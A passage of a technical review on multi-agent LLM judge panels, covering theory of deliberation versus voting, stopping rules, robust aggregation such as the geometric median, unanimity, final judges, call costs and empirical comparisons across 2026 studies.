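The independence assumption matters most, because it allows a judge to multiply the evidence from all the responses. Three judges that make the same mistake for the same reason should count as roughly one piece of evidence, but the formula counts them as three. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that copying or shared bias would break the assumption, and defend it for judges that answer at the same time. That defence covers only the first round at best, because from the second round on, every judge has read the same messages,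 and the next update counts the influence of those messages again.

The need for a sound first response is also a real restriction. Across the tests in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, at least one of five answers from copies of a model was right 79% of the time for a Qwen model and 74% for a Llama model. On about a fifth to a quarter of the questions, then, no copy began with the right answer.

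### Where the proof breaks down

Even if all six assumptions hold, one sound response does not guarantee an improvement. For example, the judge with a 41% chance of calling the "magic water" reply unsafe might read five responses. One explains the euphemism and is four times as likely under the drug interpretation. The other four treat the reply as folklore, and each is twice as likely under the folklore interpretation. Together they multiply the odds of the drug interpretation by 4/16, from 3:7 to 3:28. The judge's chance of the right verdict drops to 27%, lower than if it had read five uninformative responses. The proof compares having the sound response with not having it, and does not account for the effect of the other responses.

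The last step of the proof, which concludes that deliberation beats voting, has a separate problem. Hu and colleagues first argue that the judges' average accuracy rises in each round. They then write that a first-round majority vote is at most as accurate as the average judge, plus an error term that becomes negligible in large panels. But when judges are independent and usually right, the majority is more accurate than the average judge. If each such judge is right 60% of the time, the majority's advantage is 8 percentage points in a panel of five and about 38 in a panel of 101. If discussion makes the judges unanimous, their average accuracy must rise by at least that much for deliberation to match the first-round vote.

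The second theorem is therefore unproven, but the effect it describes can still occur. Bayes' rule moves the panel towards the right verdict when one judge's reason is much more convincing than the others' mistakes, as in the two-judge version of the example. Each team's experiments mostly favour its own theory, but the teams used different tasks, so the results don't show which model is more accurate.

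### Two regimes

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* that the two theories describe different situations. Deliberation is neutral when similar judges exchange messages on equal terms, and a vote then takes less computation. It becomes corrective when at least one judge has a sound response that can influence the others.

A right answer raises the average belief only if the judges give it more influence than a wrong one. In the five-judge example, at least one first vote is right 99% of the time, yet the average belief doesn't rise. *When Debate Helps* (2026) uses the counting model as a "truth-agnostic" baseline and notes that mixing answers cannot be expected to help without some signal that favours the true one.

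Yoa and colleagues built a system around their distinction. One model, the leader, answers alone. If the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer suggest that it is unsure, it consults one peer that challenges the answer, then if necessary one that offers support, and finally an expert. The leader makes every revision itself. In their theorem, the gain over the leader alone is at least

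share of items on which the leader is unsure × ρ × δ

where ρ is the chance that a consulted peer has a sound response and δ is the improvement from reading one. If the leader is unsure on 20% of items, ρ is 50% and δ is 10 points, the gain is one point.

Much of this result comes from its assumptions. Yoa and colleagues assume that sound responses help, and that consulting peers does no harm on average when none of them has a sound response. The study by Carro and colleagues gives reason to doubt the second assumption, because its groups of similar models abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. The theorem also compares the system only with a single model, so it does not show that the system beats a vote. Unequal roles remove the symmetry behind the martingale proof, but beliefs can then drift toward or away from the right answer. In the mixed pair above, the stronger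 judge became less accurate by listening to the weaker one.

### Giving right answers more influence

Choi and colleagues tested an extreme form of this idea, in which a judge that had given the right answer kept it for the rest of the discussion. After five rounds, the Qwen panel's accuracy in formal logic was 68%, compared with 50% in an ordinary discussion. This rule requires knowing the right answer in advance, so the result only shows how much accuracy could improve. In a practical version, a judge kept its answer if it matched the majority answer from the previous round. Average accuracy over seven tests rose from 70.8% to 75.2%, but a plain vote with no discussion reached 76.9%.

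#### Confidence

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, a judge instead adds each answer to its counts in proportion to the confidence given with it, so a hesitant answer adds less than a full vote. If judges tend to be more confident when they are right, the expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round. This makes the belief a submartingale, like a gambler's money in a game that favours the gambler.

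In the example of five judges with counts of 3 and 2, right answers might come with a confidence of 0.9 and wrong ones with 0.6. On average, three right votes then add 2.7 to the right answer's count, and two wrong votes add 1.2 to the wrong answer's. Averaged over all possible first rounds, belief in the right answer rises from 60% to about 64%. If the two confidences are swapped, it falls to about 56%. If every answer has the same confidence, however high, the process is a martingale again.

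The theorem therefore requires judges to be more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. This differs from calibration, which means that a judge is right on about 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. If a judge overstates its confidence by the same amount on every answer, it is badly calibrated, but the other judges can still use its confidence to tell which of its answers to trust. They can't do this with a judge that always reports its average accuracy, even though that judge is well calibrated. In *The Cost of Consensus*, most ratings were the maximum, so weighting votes by confidence would have been almost the same as counting them.

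Training can improve how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A standard measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 50% meaning no separation. On difficult questions, the training in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* raised this from 64% to 76% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 58% to 75% for Qwen2.5-7B. The training used questions with known answers, and such answers are hard to obtain for essays or other subjective items.

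A judge must also use the ratings it receives. During training, the models began to skip the discussion and gave only a final answer, so the researchers rewarded phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical". This encourages a model to mention the others' reasoning but does not ensure that the reasoning affects its answer.

The theorem can also fail when confidence varies erratically, because its proof treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of the averages. The example above does not depend on that step.

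#### A judge's own checking

*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds another source of information to the counting model, a private critique that each judge forms after reading the discussion. The critique adds to that judge's counts. Suppose each of the five judges has counts of 6 for the right answer and 4 against it, and each critique adds two more. If 80% of the added counts go to the right answer, the totals become 7.6 and 4.4, and the judge's belief in that answer rises from 60% to 63%. If only 60% do, the belief stays the same because the critique repeats what the judge already believed. If less than 60% do, the belief falls.

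The gains shrink over time, because two extra counts matter less once the total is large. This fits several earlier experiments, which found that most of the benefit comes in the first exchange. The theory also states mathematically a condition from the research on debate, that a judge must check an objection for itself. The paper proposes training judges to produce better critiques, since the theory does not guarantee that an untrained judge's critique will point towards the truth.

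#### Diversity

Another remedy is to start with more varied answers. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* samples ten answers and begins the discussion with the five that differ most. This raised the chance of starting with at least one correct answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama.

Under the accompanying theorem, more varied answers make success more likely, assuming that the chance of success never falls as the number of distinct answers grows. That assumption can be false under the counting model. Suppose six of the ten sampled answers are right and the other four are wrong in different ways. The most varied set of five contains one right answer and four wrong ones, so the share of right answers drops from 60% to 20%. Judges that only count votes would do worse with this set, while those that can recognise a good answer lose much less and gain on items where an ordinary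 sample would have contained no right answer.

In practice, the number of different first answers correlated only weakly with the gain from discussion (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama, across 26,624 questions). This count is also less useful when judges must choose between two candidates, because they can return only two verdicts and perhaps a tie, so any further variety has to come from their rationales.

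### When most judges share a misconception

The latent-concept model can also explain why deliberation fails. Hu and colleagues took its framework from *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024), which used it to study echo chambers. Estornell and Liu proved that if many responses point to the same concept, that concept eventually determines what a judge writes next, regardless of the other responses and the item itself.

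This effect arises because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds once for each response. Suppose a judge is 99% sure of the right interpretation after reading an item. It then reads ten responses that favour the wrong one, each twice as likely under the wrong interpretation as under the right one. The odds fall from 99:1 to 99:1,024, and the judge's belief in the right interpretation drops to about 9%. If the ten responses came from copies of one model, the judge has counted a single mistake ten times.

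Estornell and Liu say that a judge has a misconception about a type of item if a wrong concept seems to fit better than the true one on more than half of such items. Hu and colleagues assume instead that the true concept always fits best. Changing this assumption reverses the framework's result, so the panel's expected accuracy at the end of the discussion falls as more judges share a misconception. Adding judges does not help if they learned the same mistake from similar training data.

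Another theorem covers panels made of copies of one model. As the number of copies grows, the chance that another round will change which interpretation the copies rate most likely approaches zero. The result is about very large panels and is less informative about panels of three or five.

Estornell and Liu also measured how readily models follow a majority. They showed a model 11 responses to a question and varied how many supported one randomly chosen answer. The more responses supported that answer, the more likely the model was to repeat it, even though its popularity was no sign that it was right. They tested GPT-3.5, two versions of Llama and a Mistral model, all now old.

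As a remedy, they keep only the responses that differ most from one another before each new round. In the experiment, passing on five of the 11 responses made the models less likely to repeat the popular answer. They also prove that this pruning makes a panel less likely to settle on a misconception shared by at least half the judges. But pruning removes repeated responses whether they are right or wrong, so it also weakens a correct majority.

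## Ending the discussion and forming a verdict

The program that runs a panel needs one rule for ending the discussion and another for turning the judges' answers into a verdict. The simplest way to end the discussion is to stop after a fixed number of rounds, which makes the amount of computation predictable but uses as much on an easy item as on a hard one. A program can also stop once the judges agree, or after a round in which no judge changes its verdict. CollabEval checks for both. Judges who have stopped changing their verdicts may still disagree, so some items need another rule to settle them.

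### A statistical test for stability

Hu and colleagues, who proposed the latent-concept model of deliberation, designed a stopping rule that looks at a whole set of items at once. Seven copies of a model judge every item, and after each round the program takes four steps:

1. **Count.** For each item, it counts how many of the seven judgements are correct, from 0 to 7.
2. **Fit.** It describes the spread of these counts with a mixture of two Beta-Binomial distributions.
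3. **Compare.** It measures how far the fitted distribution has moved since the previous round, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.
4. **Stop.** It ends the discussion when this statistic has stayed below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

A binomial distribution describes the number of heads in seven tosses of the same coin. In a Beta-Binomial distribution, each item has its own coin, and the chance of heads varies across items along a smooth curve. Mixing two of these distributions allows for two peaks, such as one for items that most judges get right and one for items that most get wrong. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating which distribution each item came from and adjusting the distributions to match.

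The fitted curve gives the share of items on which a judge's chance of being right is below any chosen value. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest change in that share, at any value, between two rounds. For example, if the share of items on which that chance is below 50% falls from 40% to 33%, the statistic is at least 0.07 and the discussion continues.

Across 22 combinations of model and dataset, the rule stopped the discussion after 2 to 8 rounds, and accuracy was at most 1.03 points lower than after ten rounds. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on JudgeBench, a set of paired answers, raising the threshold shortened the discussion from all ten rounds at 0.01 to six at 0.05 and four at 0.20.

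Ten rounds is a long debate to compare against, however. Hu and colleagues also ran the Gemini panels for exactly three rounds, and accuracy was only 0.03 to 0.61 points lower than with the stability rule, well within the margin of error. They write that their rule used fewer rounds on average, but in these tests it used between four and eight.

### What the rule needs to observe

Counting correct judgements requires knowing the right answers, and an evaluator who knows them for every item doesn't need a panel. In practice, the rule can only help the evaluator choose a number of rounds on a labelled sample and use that number for everything else. Plotting accuracy by round on the same sample would be a more direct way to choose it. In pairwise comparisons, the program could count the votes for the first answer, which requires no labels, but Hu and colleagues do not report testing this version.

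Even with labels, the rule detects only that the judgements have stopped changing. Once the judges on a panel are all right or all wrong, the panel's count rarely changes, so the statistic falls in either case. Most panels on JudgeBench had reached this point by the second round of discussion. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the Gemma 3 4B panel met the test for stability after five rounds with an accuracy of 41.5%.

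Convergence also hides which items were doubtful. A 4–3 split before the discussion may become a 7–0 vote after it, making the verdict look as reliable as one on an easy item. The evaluator should therefore keep the first-round judgements, whichever stopping rule the program uses.

### Stopping when the answer is probably right

Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested whether the degree of agreement can reveal when an answer is right. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro discussed school maths problems and multiple-choice knowledge questions. After each round, a further call to Claude rated their agreement from 0 to 1. From 40 labelled items per task, the program had learned which ratings tend to accompany right and wrong final answers. It then added up the evidence from each round:

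evidence = sum over rounds of log(probability of the rating if right / probability if wrong)

The program used a standard statistical procedure called a sequential probability ratio test, stopping when the evidence reached odds of 19 to 1 in either direction, or after eight rounds.

In maths, the average rating was 0.85 for right answers and 0.38 for wrong ones, and the program nearly always stopped after one round. On the knowledge questions, the average was 0.93 for right answers and 0.95 for wrong ones, so the ratings were no help in telling them apart, and 99.5% of discussions ran to the limit.

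| Procedure | Maths: accuracy | Maths: calls per item | Knowledge: accuracy | Knowledge: calls per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote without discussion | 99.0% | 3 | 94.4% | 3 |
| Five rounds | 99.0% | 15 | 93.8% | 15 |
| Sequential test | 97.0% | 4.06 | 94.2% | 31.96 |

None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant, and the plain vote was the cheapest procedure on both tasks. The ratings for wrong answers also come from very few cases, since at these accuracies 40 items would contain two or three wrong answers on the knowledge questions and perhaps one in maths. Still, the result for knowledge questions fits what Hu and colleagues found, since models that agree on a wrong answer can look just like models that agree on a right one.

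Other methods rely more on labelled examples. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) compares the current discussion with similar earlier ones whose outcomes are known, and calculates a lower bound on the answer's reliability. The method accepts the answer once this bound passes a threshold, and otherwise defers the decision. If the method's assumptions hold, the chance of accepting a wrong answer stays within a limit the user sets, which stopping at unanimity does not guarantee.

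*Meta-Moderator* (Hu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to decide both when to stop the discussion and what the answer is. The model reads the latest answers from two other models, then either asks for another round or gives a final answer. Training rewarded it for stopping once at least one of the two had the right answer, and for then giving that answer. It needs no labels after training. The trained version beat the untrained one in nine of ten tests. With Llama 3.1 8B on general knowledge questions, for example, it scored 67.2%, compared with 61.6% for the untrained version and 61.8% for a majority vote. But a majority vote is a weak comparison here, because any disagreement between two models is a tie. The questions also had known answers, which are harder to collect for essays.

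### Averages, medians and a judge that fails

Averaging works well when judges' errors are small and as likely to be high as low. But some programs record a score of zero when a judge refuses to answer or returns garbled output. If two judges give an essay a 4 and the program records a 0 for the third, the average is 2.7, while the median is still 4.

Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, found that such failures are common enough to matter. Across 13 judges, the program failed to read 0.6% of outputs on one dataset and 3.4% on another. For the smallest judge, Gemma 4B, the figure reached 33% on multilingual items. The paper then proves that a single corrupted judge can shift a panel's average without limit. If one of N judges fails on a share α of items, then

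expected shift in the average = α × (average score when it fails − true score) / N

When the verdict is the average of the judges' scores, adding judges reduces the weight of each score. If the program accepts scores outside the scale, one judge can always cancel that benefit by giving a more extreme score. Rejecting those scores limits how far one judge can move the average. On a scale from 0 to 4, one judge in three can move it by at most 4/3 of a point.

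Acharya and colleagues replace the average with the geometric median. If each judge scores several attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness, its scores define a point in space. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' points. The average minimises the total *squared* distance, which gives distant points more influence. Under the geometric median, each judge has equal influence however distant its point is, so a corrupted minority cannot move the result arbitrarily far. For a single attribute, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

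One simpler alternative is to take the median of each attribute separately, but this ignores odd combinations of scores. Another is to drop the judges with the most extreme scores, but this requires guessing how many judges have failed.

To compare the geometric median with the average, the researchers deliberately corrupted some of the scores. In one test, they set every attribute in 30% of the judgements to the top or bottom of the scale at random. A panel of three small models then had an RMSE of 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the average. When the researchers replaced scores with zeros or reversed them on the scale, the two methods' errors differed by at most about 0.3 for the panel they plotted. Without corruption, the geometric median's error was typically less than 1% higher than the average's, and at most 6.4% higher.

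The paper's most dramatic result is less useful because both methods failed. When 40% of judgements were replaced by numbers far outside the 0-to-4 scale, the average had an RMSE of about 4,951 and the geometric median about 9.2. At that rate, at least two of the three judgements are corrupted on about 35% of items, and no median is reliable when most of its inputs are corrupted. A median also can't correct an ordinary mistake that most judges share.

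Acharya and colleagues note that their analysis does not directly apply to judges that discuss. The median protects only the last step, and by then a failed judgement may already have influenced the other judges. If the two sound judges in the essay example read the recorded 0 and lower their own scores to 3, the median is 3. The program therefore needs to catch a failed judgement before passing it to the other judges.

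### Majority or unanimity

When the verdict is to accept or reject something, the evaluator can choose how many votes acceptance requires. A majority suits cases where accepting a bad item is about as harmful as rejecting a good one. If accepting a bad item is much worse, the evaluator can require unanimity.

In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested unanimous panels on database queries. Six models each wrote one query for each of 82 requests about an online shop, such as finding customers with above-average spending. A query counted as correct if it returned the same results as a human-written query on ten different databases. The six models then judged all 492 queries without discussion, and the researchers evaluated every possible panel of one to six judges.

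Adding a judge to a unanimous panel can only reduce the number of queries it accepts, both wrong and correct. If each judge accepted 95% of correct queries and 60% of wrong ones, and their errors were independent, the rates would be:

| Judges on the panel | 1 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct queries accepted | 95% | 86% | 74% |
| Wrong queries accepted | 60% | 22% | 5% |

The real panels improved much more slowly. Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best panels of two or three also accepted nearly all the correct queries, but they still accepted only somewhat less than 60% of the wrong ones. Judges that miss the same mistakes would produce this pattern. Panels of four or five accepted far fewer wrong queries but also rejected more correct ones.

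The choice of models mattered as well as their number, and panels that included the weaker models tended to be worse at telling correct queries from wrong ones. The rates for wrong queries are uncertain, though, because five of the six models answered almost every request correctly, leaving few wrong queries to judge. Ullah and Serwadda did not test majority voting on the same panels.

Requiring unanimity is a safeguard only if each judge can maintain an objection. When discussion brings nearly every panel to agreement, as it did on JudgeBench, requiring unanimity afterwards adds little protection. An evaluator who wants each judge to have a veto should apply it to the first-round judgements.

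### A final judge for disputed cases

A final judge can weigh reasons that a vote count or an average score leaves out. In tests by Ma and colleagues, using a final judge resisted bias better than having a judge answer a critic. To save money, a program can call the final judge only when the panel disagrees.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* takes this approach. Its three judges examined 249 cases in which an AI agent had submitted faulty simulation code, and labelled what had gone wrong with the agent's own checks, such as tests that covered too few situations or repeated the error in the code. All three chose identical labels in 104 cases, and those labels became final. The other 145 cases went to the final judge, GPT-6 Astra, which did not see the three judges' names. It was instructed to reassess the evidence and not to follow the majority or any particular judge.

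More than half the cases went to the final judge, partly because disagreement on a single label made a case disputed. A majority vote on each label would have settled all 145 cases without further calls, since three yes-or-no votes cannot tie. With the extra calls, the final judge took a fresh look at the evidence in disputed cases but not in unanimous ones.

### The cost in model calls

The procedure used 747 calls for the first judgements and 145 for the final judge, a total of 892 before any retries. Sending every case to the final judge would have raised the total to 996. A second round among the three judges on only the disputed cases would have added 435 calls instead of 145.

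| Procedure | Calls per item with N judges | Example with three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Vote, average or median | N | 3 |
| Final judge for disputed items only | N + share of items disputed | 3.6 in the simulation study |
| Final judge for every item | N + 1 | 4 |
| R rounds, including the first | N × R | 15 for five rounds |
| Agreement rated after every round | (N + 1) × number of rounds | 4 to 32 in Morandi's tests |

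With seven judges, stopping after five rounds instead of ten saves up to 35 calls per item, and stopping after three saves another 14. Each call also takes more computation once judges read one another's responses. In the JudgeBench tests with Gemma 3 4B, the average item was about 1,150 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and the average response about 175. Adding the other six judges' responses would therefore nearly double the prompt's length.

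## Deliberation compared with voting, a single judge and solitary revision

Unlike a single judge, a deliberating panel has several members, who each look at the item more than once and read one another's views. Any of these differences could make the panel's verdicts more accurate. To measure the effect of exchanging views, an evaluator has to compare the panel with procedures that leave out the exchange.

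### The comparisons a fair test needs

The easiest baseline for deliberation to beat is the average judge, whose accuracy is what an evaluator can expect from asking one randomly chosen panel member once. The best judge is harder to beat. Mistral Large alone did better than CollabEval at rating the consistency of summaries. An evaluator needs human judgments to identify the best judge, and should do so on items outside the test, because the top judge's lead in a test is usually partly luck.

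Comparing discussion with voting is fair only if both use the same amount of computation. Three judges that each answer in three rounds make nine calls, so their result should be compared with a vote of nine independent answers. Even then, the discussion uses more computation because its prompts are longer.

Finally, deliberation can be compared with judges that revise alone. Each judge rereads its own first judgement and may change it, but sees nothing from the others. Models sometimes catch their own mistakes on a second look, and without this comparison those corrections would be attributed to discussion.

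### Counting corrected and lost judgements

The net gain from a discussion is the number of errors it corrects minus the number of correct judgements it loses. Suppose 60 of 100 judgements start out right. If the discussion corrects 30% of the 40 errors and loses 20% of the 60 correct judgements, it gains 12 and loses 12, and accuracy stays at 60%. The same two rates give different results for weaker and stronger judges:

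| Right at the start | Errors corrected (30%) | Correct judgements lost (20%) | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18 | 8 | 50 |
| 60 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| 80 | 6 | 16 | 70 |

If a is the share of judgements that start right, c the share of errors corrected and l the share of correct judgements lost, then

net gain = (1 − a) × c − a × l

The gain is zero when a = c / (c + l), which is 60% in this example. Good judges have many more correct judgements than errors, so discussion can lower their accuracy even if each error is more likely to change than each correct judgement.

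These rates are easy to misread without the models' starting accuracy. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Qwen models discussing hard multiple-choice questions corrected 18.9% of their errors and gave up 12.9% of their correct answers. A single Qwen model answered 57.3% of the questions correctly. At that starting accuracy, the models would correct about eight errors in every 100 answers and lose about seven correct ones. The paper treats the exchange as constructive and attributes the team's disappointing accuracy to the final vote, but the discussion produced almost no gain for the vote to lose. On hard maths problems, Ministral gave up 70% of its correct answers and corrected 10.7% of its errors. Those rates lower accuracy unless fewer than about 13% of the answers start out right.

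### Tests in which models judged

Hu and colleagues compared their seven-judge panels, after up to ten rounds, with a majority vote on six datasets. The table shows how many percentage points deliberation gained or lost relative to the vote. LLMBar and JudgeBench consist of paired answers, MLLM-Judge and JudgeAnything involve images, and BIG-Bench tests general reasoning.

| Dataset | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
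|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | +1.0 | +3.6 | +2.3 | +4.1 |
| JudgeBench | +2.1 | +0.2 | −1.9 | +1.9 |
| TruthfulQA | +1.5 | −3.9 | +1.4 | +2.3 |
| MLLM-Judge | +1.1 | −0.5 | – | +1.3 |
| JudgeAnything | 0.0 | −0.8 | – | +2.3 |
| BIG-Bench | +0.3 | −4.4 | −7.8 | +0.8 |

Deliberation won 15 of the 22 comparisons, lost six and tied one, but its average gain was 0.3 points. Only five of the differences are larger than the error Hu and colleagues state for each accuracy figure, and three of those five are losses. The other two are gains on LLMBar, where one answer follows the user's instructions and the other doesn't.

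Hu and colleagues suggest that deliberation helps most on hard tasks, where judges disagree at first. That fits the large losses on BIG-Bench, where the models were already fairly accurate. It fits less well with JudgeBench, one of the hardest datasets, where the gains were small. The choice of model mattered at least as much. With Gemini and Gemma, deliberation never did worse than voting, but with Qwen it lost four of six comparisons. The discussions could take up to 70 calls per item, while the vote took seven. The comparison doesn't include a vote with a similar number of calls, or judges that revise alone.

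Deliberation did worse than voting or a single judge when the judges had a reference answer. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, asked models with at most 14 billion parameters whether a solution to a maths, science or general reasoning question was correct. Each configuration made 64,824 judgements. The best single judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time, and the best vote of three judges was right 89.61% of the time. The best deliberating panel, three copies of Qwen3 4B, was right 87.04% of the time, compared with 87.81% for the same model judging alone. The best panel of different models was 3.29 percentage points less accurate than its strongest member.

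Laddha and colleagues suggest that a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives judges little to discuss, so a confident mistake can spread to a judge that was right. The reference answer probably adds to this problem, because judges that can all compare the solution with the right answer have few new facts to offer one another.

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) found no consistent difference between a panel of three judges and a single judge on a related task, deciding whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. Across six datasets, the panel scored between 8.5 points higher and 4.4 points lower than the single judge. It was reliably better on two datasets and reliably worse on one, and the other three results were unclear. The panel and the single judge used different variants of the model, so discussion may not explain any of these differences. Rewriting the panel's prompts to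 put scepticism first raised its accuracy by 5 to 6 points in two tests, which is about as large as many of the effects that other studies attribute to discussion.

### Voting on questions with known answers

Choi and colleagues found that voting was better on average than deliberation. They had panels of five copies of a model answer questions from seven datasets, and tried three ways of connecting the copies and three lengths of discussion. With Qwen2.5 7B, voting averaged 76.9% accuracy and the best form of deliberation 73.8%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%.

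For Qwen, nearly all of the gap comes from one dataset of simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the best overall form of deliberation, two rounds in which every copy read all the others' responses, scored 76%. Across the other six datasets, the two averages are almost equal. Llama's vote still led by more than two points without arithmetic. When Choi and colleagues repeated two of the tests with a larger Qwen model, the vote and the best discussions were within a point of each other.

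Only one of the seven datasets resembles evaluation. It asks which of two chatbot replies people preferred, and deliberation did slightly better on it than voting. When every Qwen copy read all the others, accuracy was between 49.7% and 50.7%, depending on the number of rounds, compared with 48.7% for voting. For Llama it was between 52.3% and 52.7%, compared with 49.7%. Random choice would be right half the time, so none of these procedures predicted people's preferences well. The figures are consistent with a sample of 300 questions, which would make Qwen's lead three to six questions and Llama's eight or nine, so this is weak evidence for deliberation.

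The advantage of discussion shrinks further when the methods compared use the same amount of compute. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models in groups of three that answered in three rounds. Discussion beat a single answer by 3.3 points on school maths and by 5.7 and 6.6 points on two sets of multiple-choice questions. It did no better on any task than a vote of nine independent answers from the same model. In a separate test with mixed teams, accuracy was 84.6% after the first round and 87.2% after the second, and did not improve in later rounds.

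*PACE* (2026) collected 96 comparisons in which a single model could use as many tokens as a group. The groups were 0.7 points less accurate on average and were more accurate in a third of the comparisons. In one exception, on 1,000 difficult multiple-choice questions, debate beat a vote that used a similar amount of computation by 1.3 points. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also set equal limits on computation and found that discussion beat voting only slightly, because many of its wins and losses cancelled out.

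Despite these averages, an evaluator might still gain by limiting discussion to the items where it helps. But the evaluator would have to identify those items beforehand, and disagreement alone doesn't show whether the majority or the minority is right.

### Revising alone

*The Cost of Consensus* gave teams of ten identical models three attempts at each question. In one condition, each model read the other nine answers and rationales before revising. In another, it saw only its own previous answer. As a control, some models read reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether adding irrelevant text to the prompt changes answers. A vote then decided the team's answer.

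| Task and model | Single answer | Deliberation | Unrelated reasoning | Revision alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: Qwen | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Maths: Ministral | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Maths: Llama | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Multiple choice: Qwen | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Multiple choice: Ministral | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Multiple choice: Llama | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

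Solitary revision beat deliberation in all six comparisons. On maths, deliberation more than doubled Qwen's accuracy compared with a single answer, but revising alone improved it slightly more. In five of the six comparisons, models did better after reading about unrelated problems than after reading relevant answers. Deliberation also used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens as solitary revision, mostly because each model had to read so much.

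Some of the differences are small, and both of Llama's could be due to chance. Except for Qwen on maths, the stated margins of error are calculated as if three runs of the same 100 questions were 300 different questions, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Ministral's gap on maths is too large to be explained by this. The models were small, had no assigned roles, and solved problems instead of judging answers.

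In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) used a similar control with judges. Seven models from seven companies decided whether programs were correct, and a full set of software tests supplied the right answers. The judges first worked alone, then read the other six verdicts with up to 400 characters of reasoning from each. On the 291 programs with usable verdicts in every round, one exchange raised the share of unanimous panels from 39.5% to 95.2%. About 240 individual judgements changed, but only two panel verdicts did. Both went from wrong to right, which raised accuracy from 91.8% to 92.4%. Most of the other changes were judges in the minority joining an existing majority, which left the panel's verdict the same.

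A rise in agreement is poor evidence that judges have persuaded one another, because much of it can occur without discussion. When Shu told judges to take a second careful look without showing them any other verdicts, unanimity on 280 programs rose from 43.2% to 83.6%, about four-fifths of the increase that the full discussion produced. Showing judges the real verdicts without reasons brought unanimity to about 90%, and adding the reasons raised it by another 4.3 points.

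The exchange also made the panel's errors harder to detect. Before it, the panel split on 16 of its 24 errors, so an evaluator who sent split votes to a human would have caught two-thirds of them. After three exchanges, the panel made 22 errors, all by unanimous vote.

However, Shu's test may understate what discussion can do. It began with 600 programs and lost more than half because at least one judge, usually the same one, gave an unreadable reply. The programs that dropped out in the first exchange were much harder. The panel's initial vote was right on 70.8% of them, compared with 92.0% of those that remained, so discussion had more room to correct errors on the programs that dropped out.

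### Writing answers is a different task

Some of the worst results for deliberation come from tests in which models write an answer together. In *From Debate to Deliberation* (2026), three AI judges rated written answers from 1 to 10, and all three rated those from an unstructured debate lowest. Gemini, for example, gave them an average of 6.97, compared with 9.12 for answers from a single model and 9.24 for answers chosen by a vote. However, the judges read only four answers from each procedure. On a separate benchmark of 270 questions, the best single answer from a pool of models had a win rate of 82.5%, compared with 13.8% for the best of three deliberation protocols.

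Neither result shows that deliberating judges do badly. A group that writes together can dilute a good answer with weaker material, while a panel of judges usually returns only a score or a choice. The procedure that did best on the benchmark was picking the best answer from a pool, which itself requires good judging.

### Measuring the discussion itself

When there is no right answer to check against, an evaluator can still examine how the participants reached agreement. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) propose four measures for this in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*. Participants state their position after each round on a scale from −2 to 2, and a separate model rates the quality of their reasons from 0 to 1.

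| Measure | How to calculate it | Problem it should reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | The average size of a change in position, weighted by the quality of the reasons | Nobody moves, or participants move without good reasons |
| Responsiveness | How often a participant moves closer to the others' previous average, with the same weighting | Participants ignore one another |
| Influence asymmetry | 1 − H / log A, where A is the number of participants and H is the entropy of their shares of influence | One participant dominates |
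| Balance | (1 − largest fall in disagreement in one round / total fall) × (1 − share of possible reversals that occurred) | Agreement comes all at once, or disagreement rises and falls erratically |

A participant gains influence when others move towards its previous position. Asymmetry is 0 when all participants have equal influence, which is when entropy is highest, and 1 when one participant has all the influence. If three participants have shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, asymmetry is about 0.42.

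Pitre and colleagues showed people pairs of discussions about politics or city planning and asked which was better. Choosing by the average of the four measures matched the human majority in 70% to 75% of cases, while choosing by whether a discussion reached consensus matched it in 51% to 57%. The higher agreement is partly to be expected, because the researchers had told people to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence, which the measures are meant to capture.

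A test on 100 multiple-choice questions provides more independent evidence. The combined measures correlated more strongly with whether the final answer was correct (rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.57) than consensus did (0.17 to 0.20). When most participants began with a wrong answer, the group reached the right one in 74% of discussions that scored well on the measures and 40% of those that scored badly. Part of this difference follows from how the measures are defined, because engagement counts changes of answer, and a group can hardly recover from a wrong majority without them.

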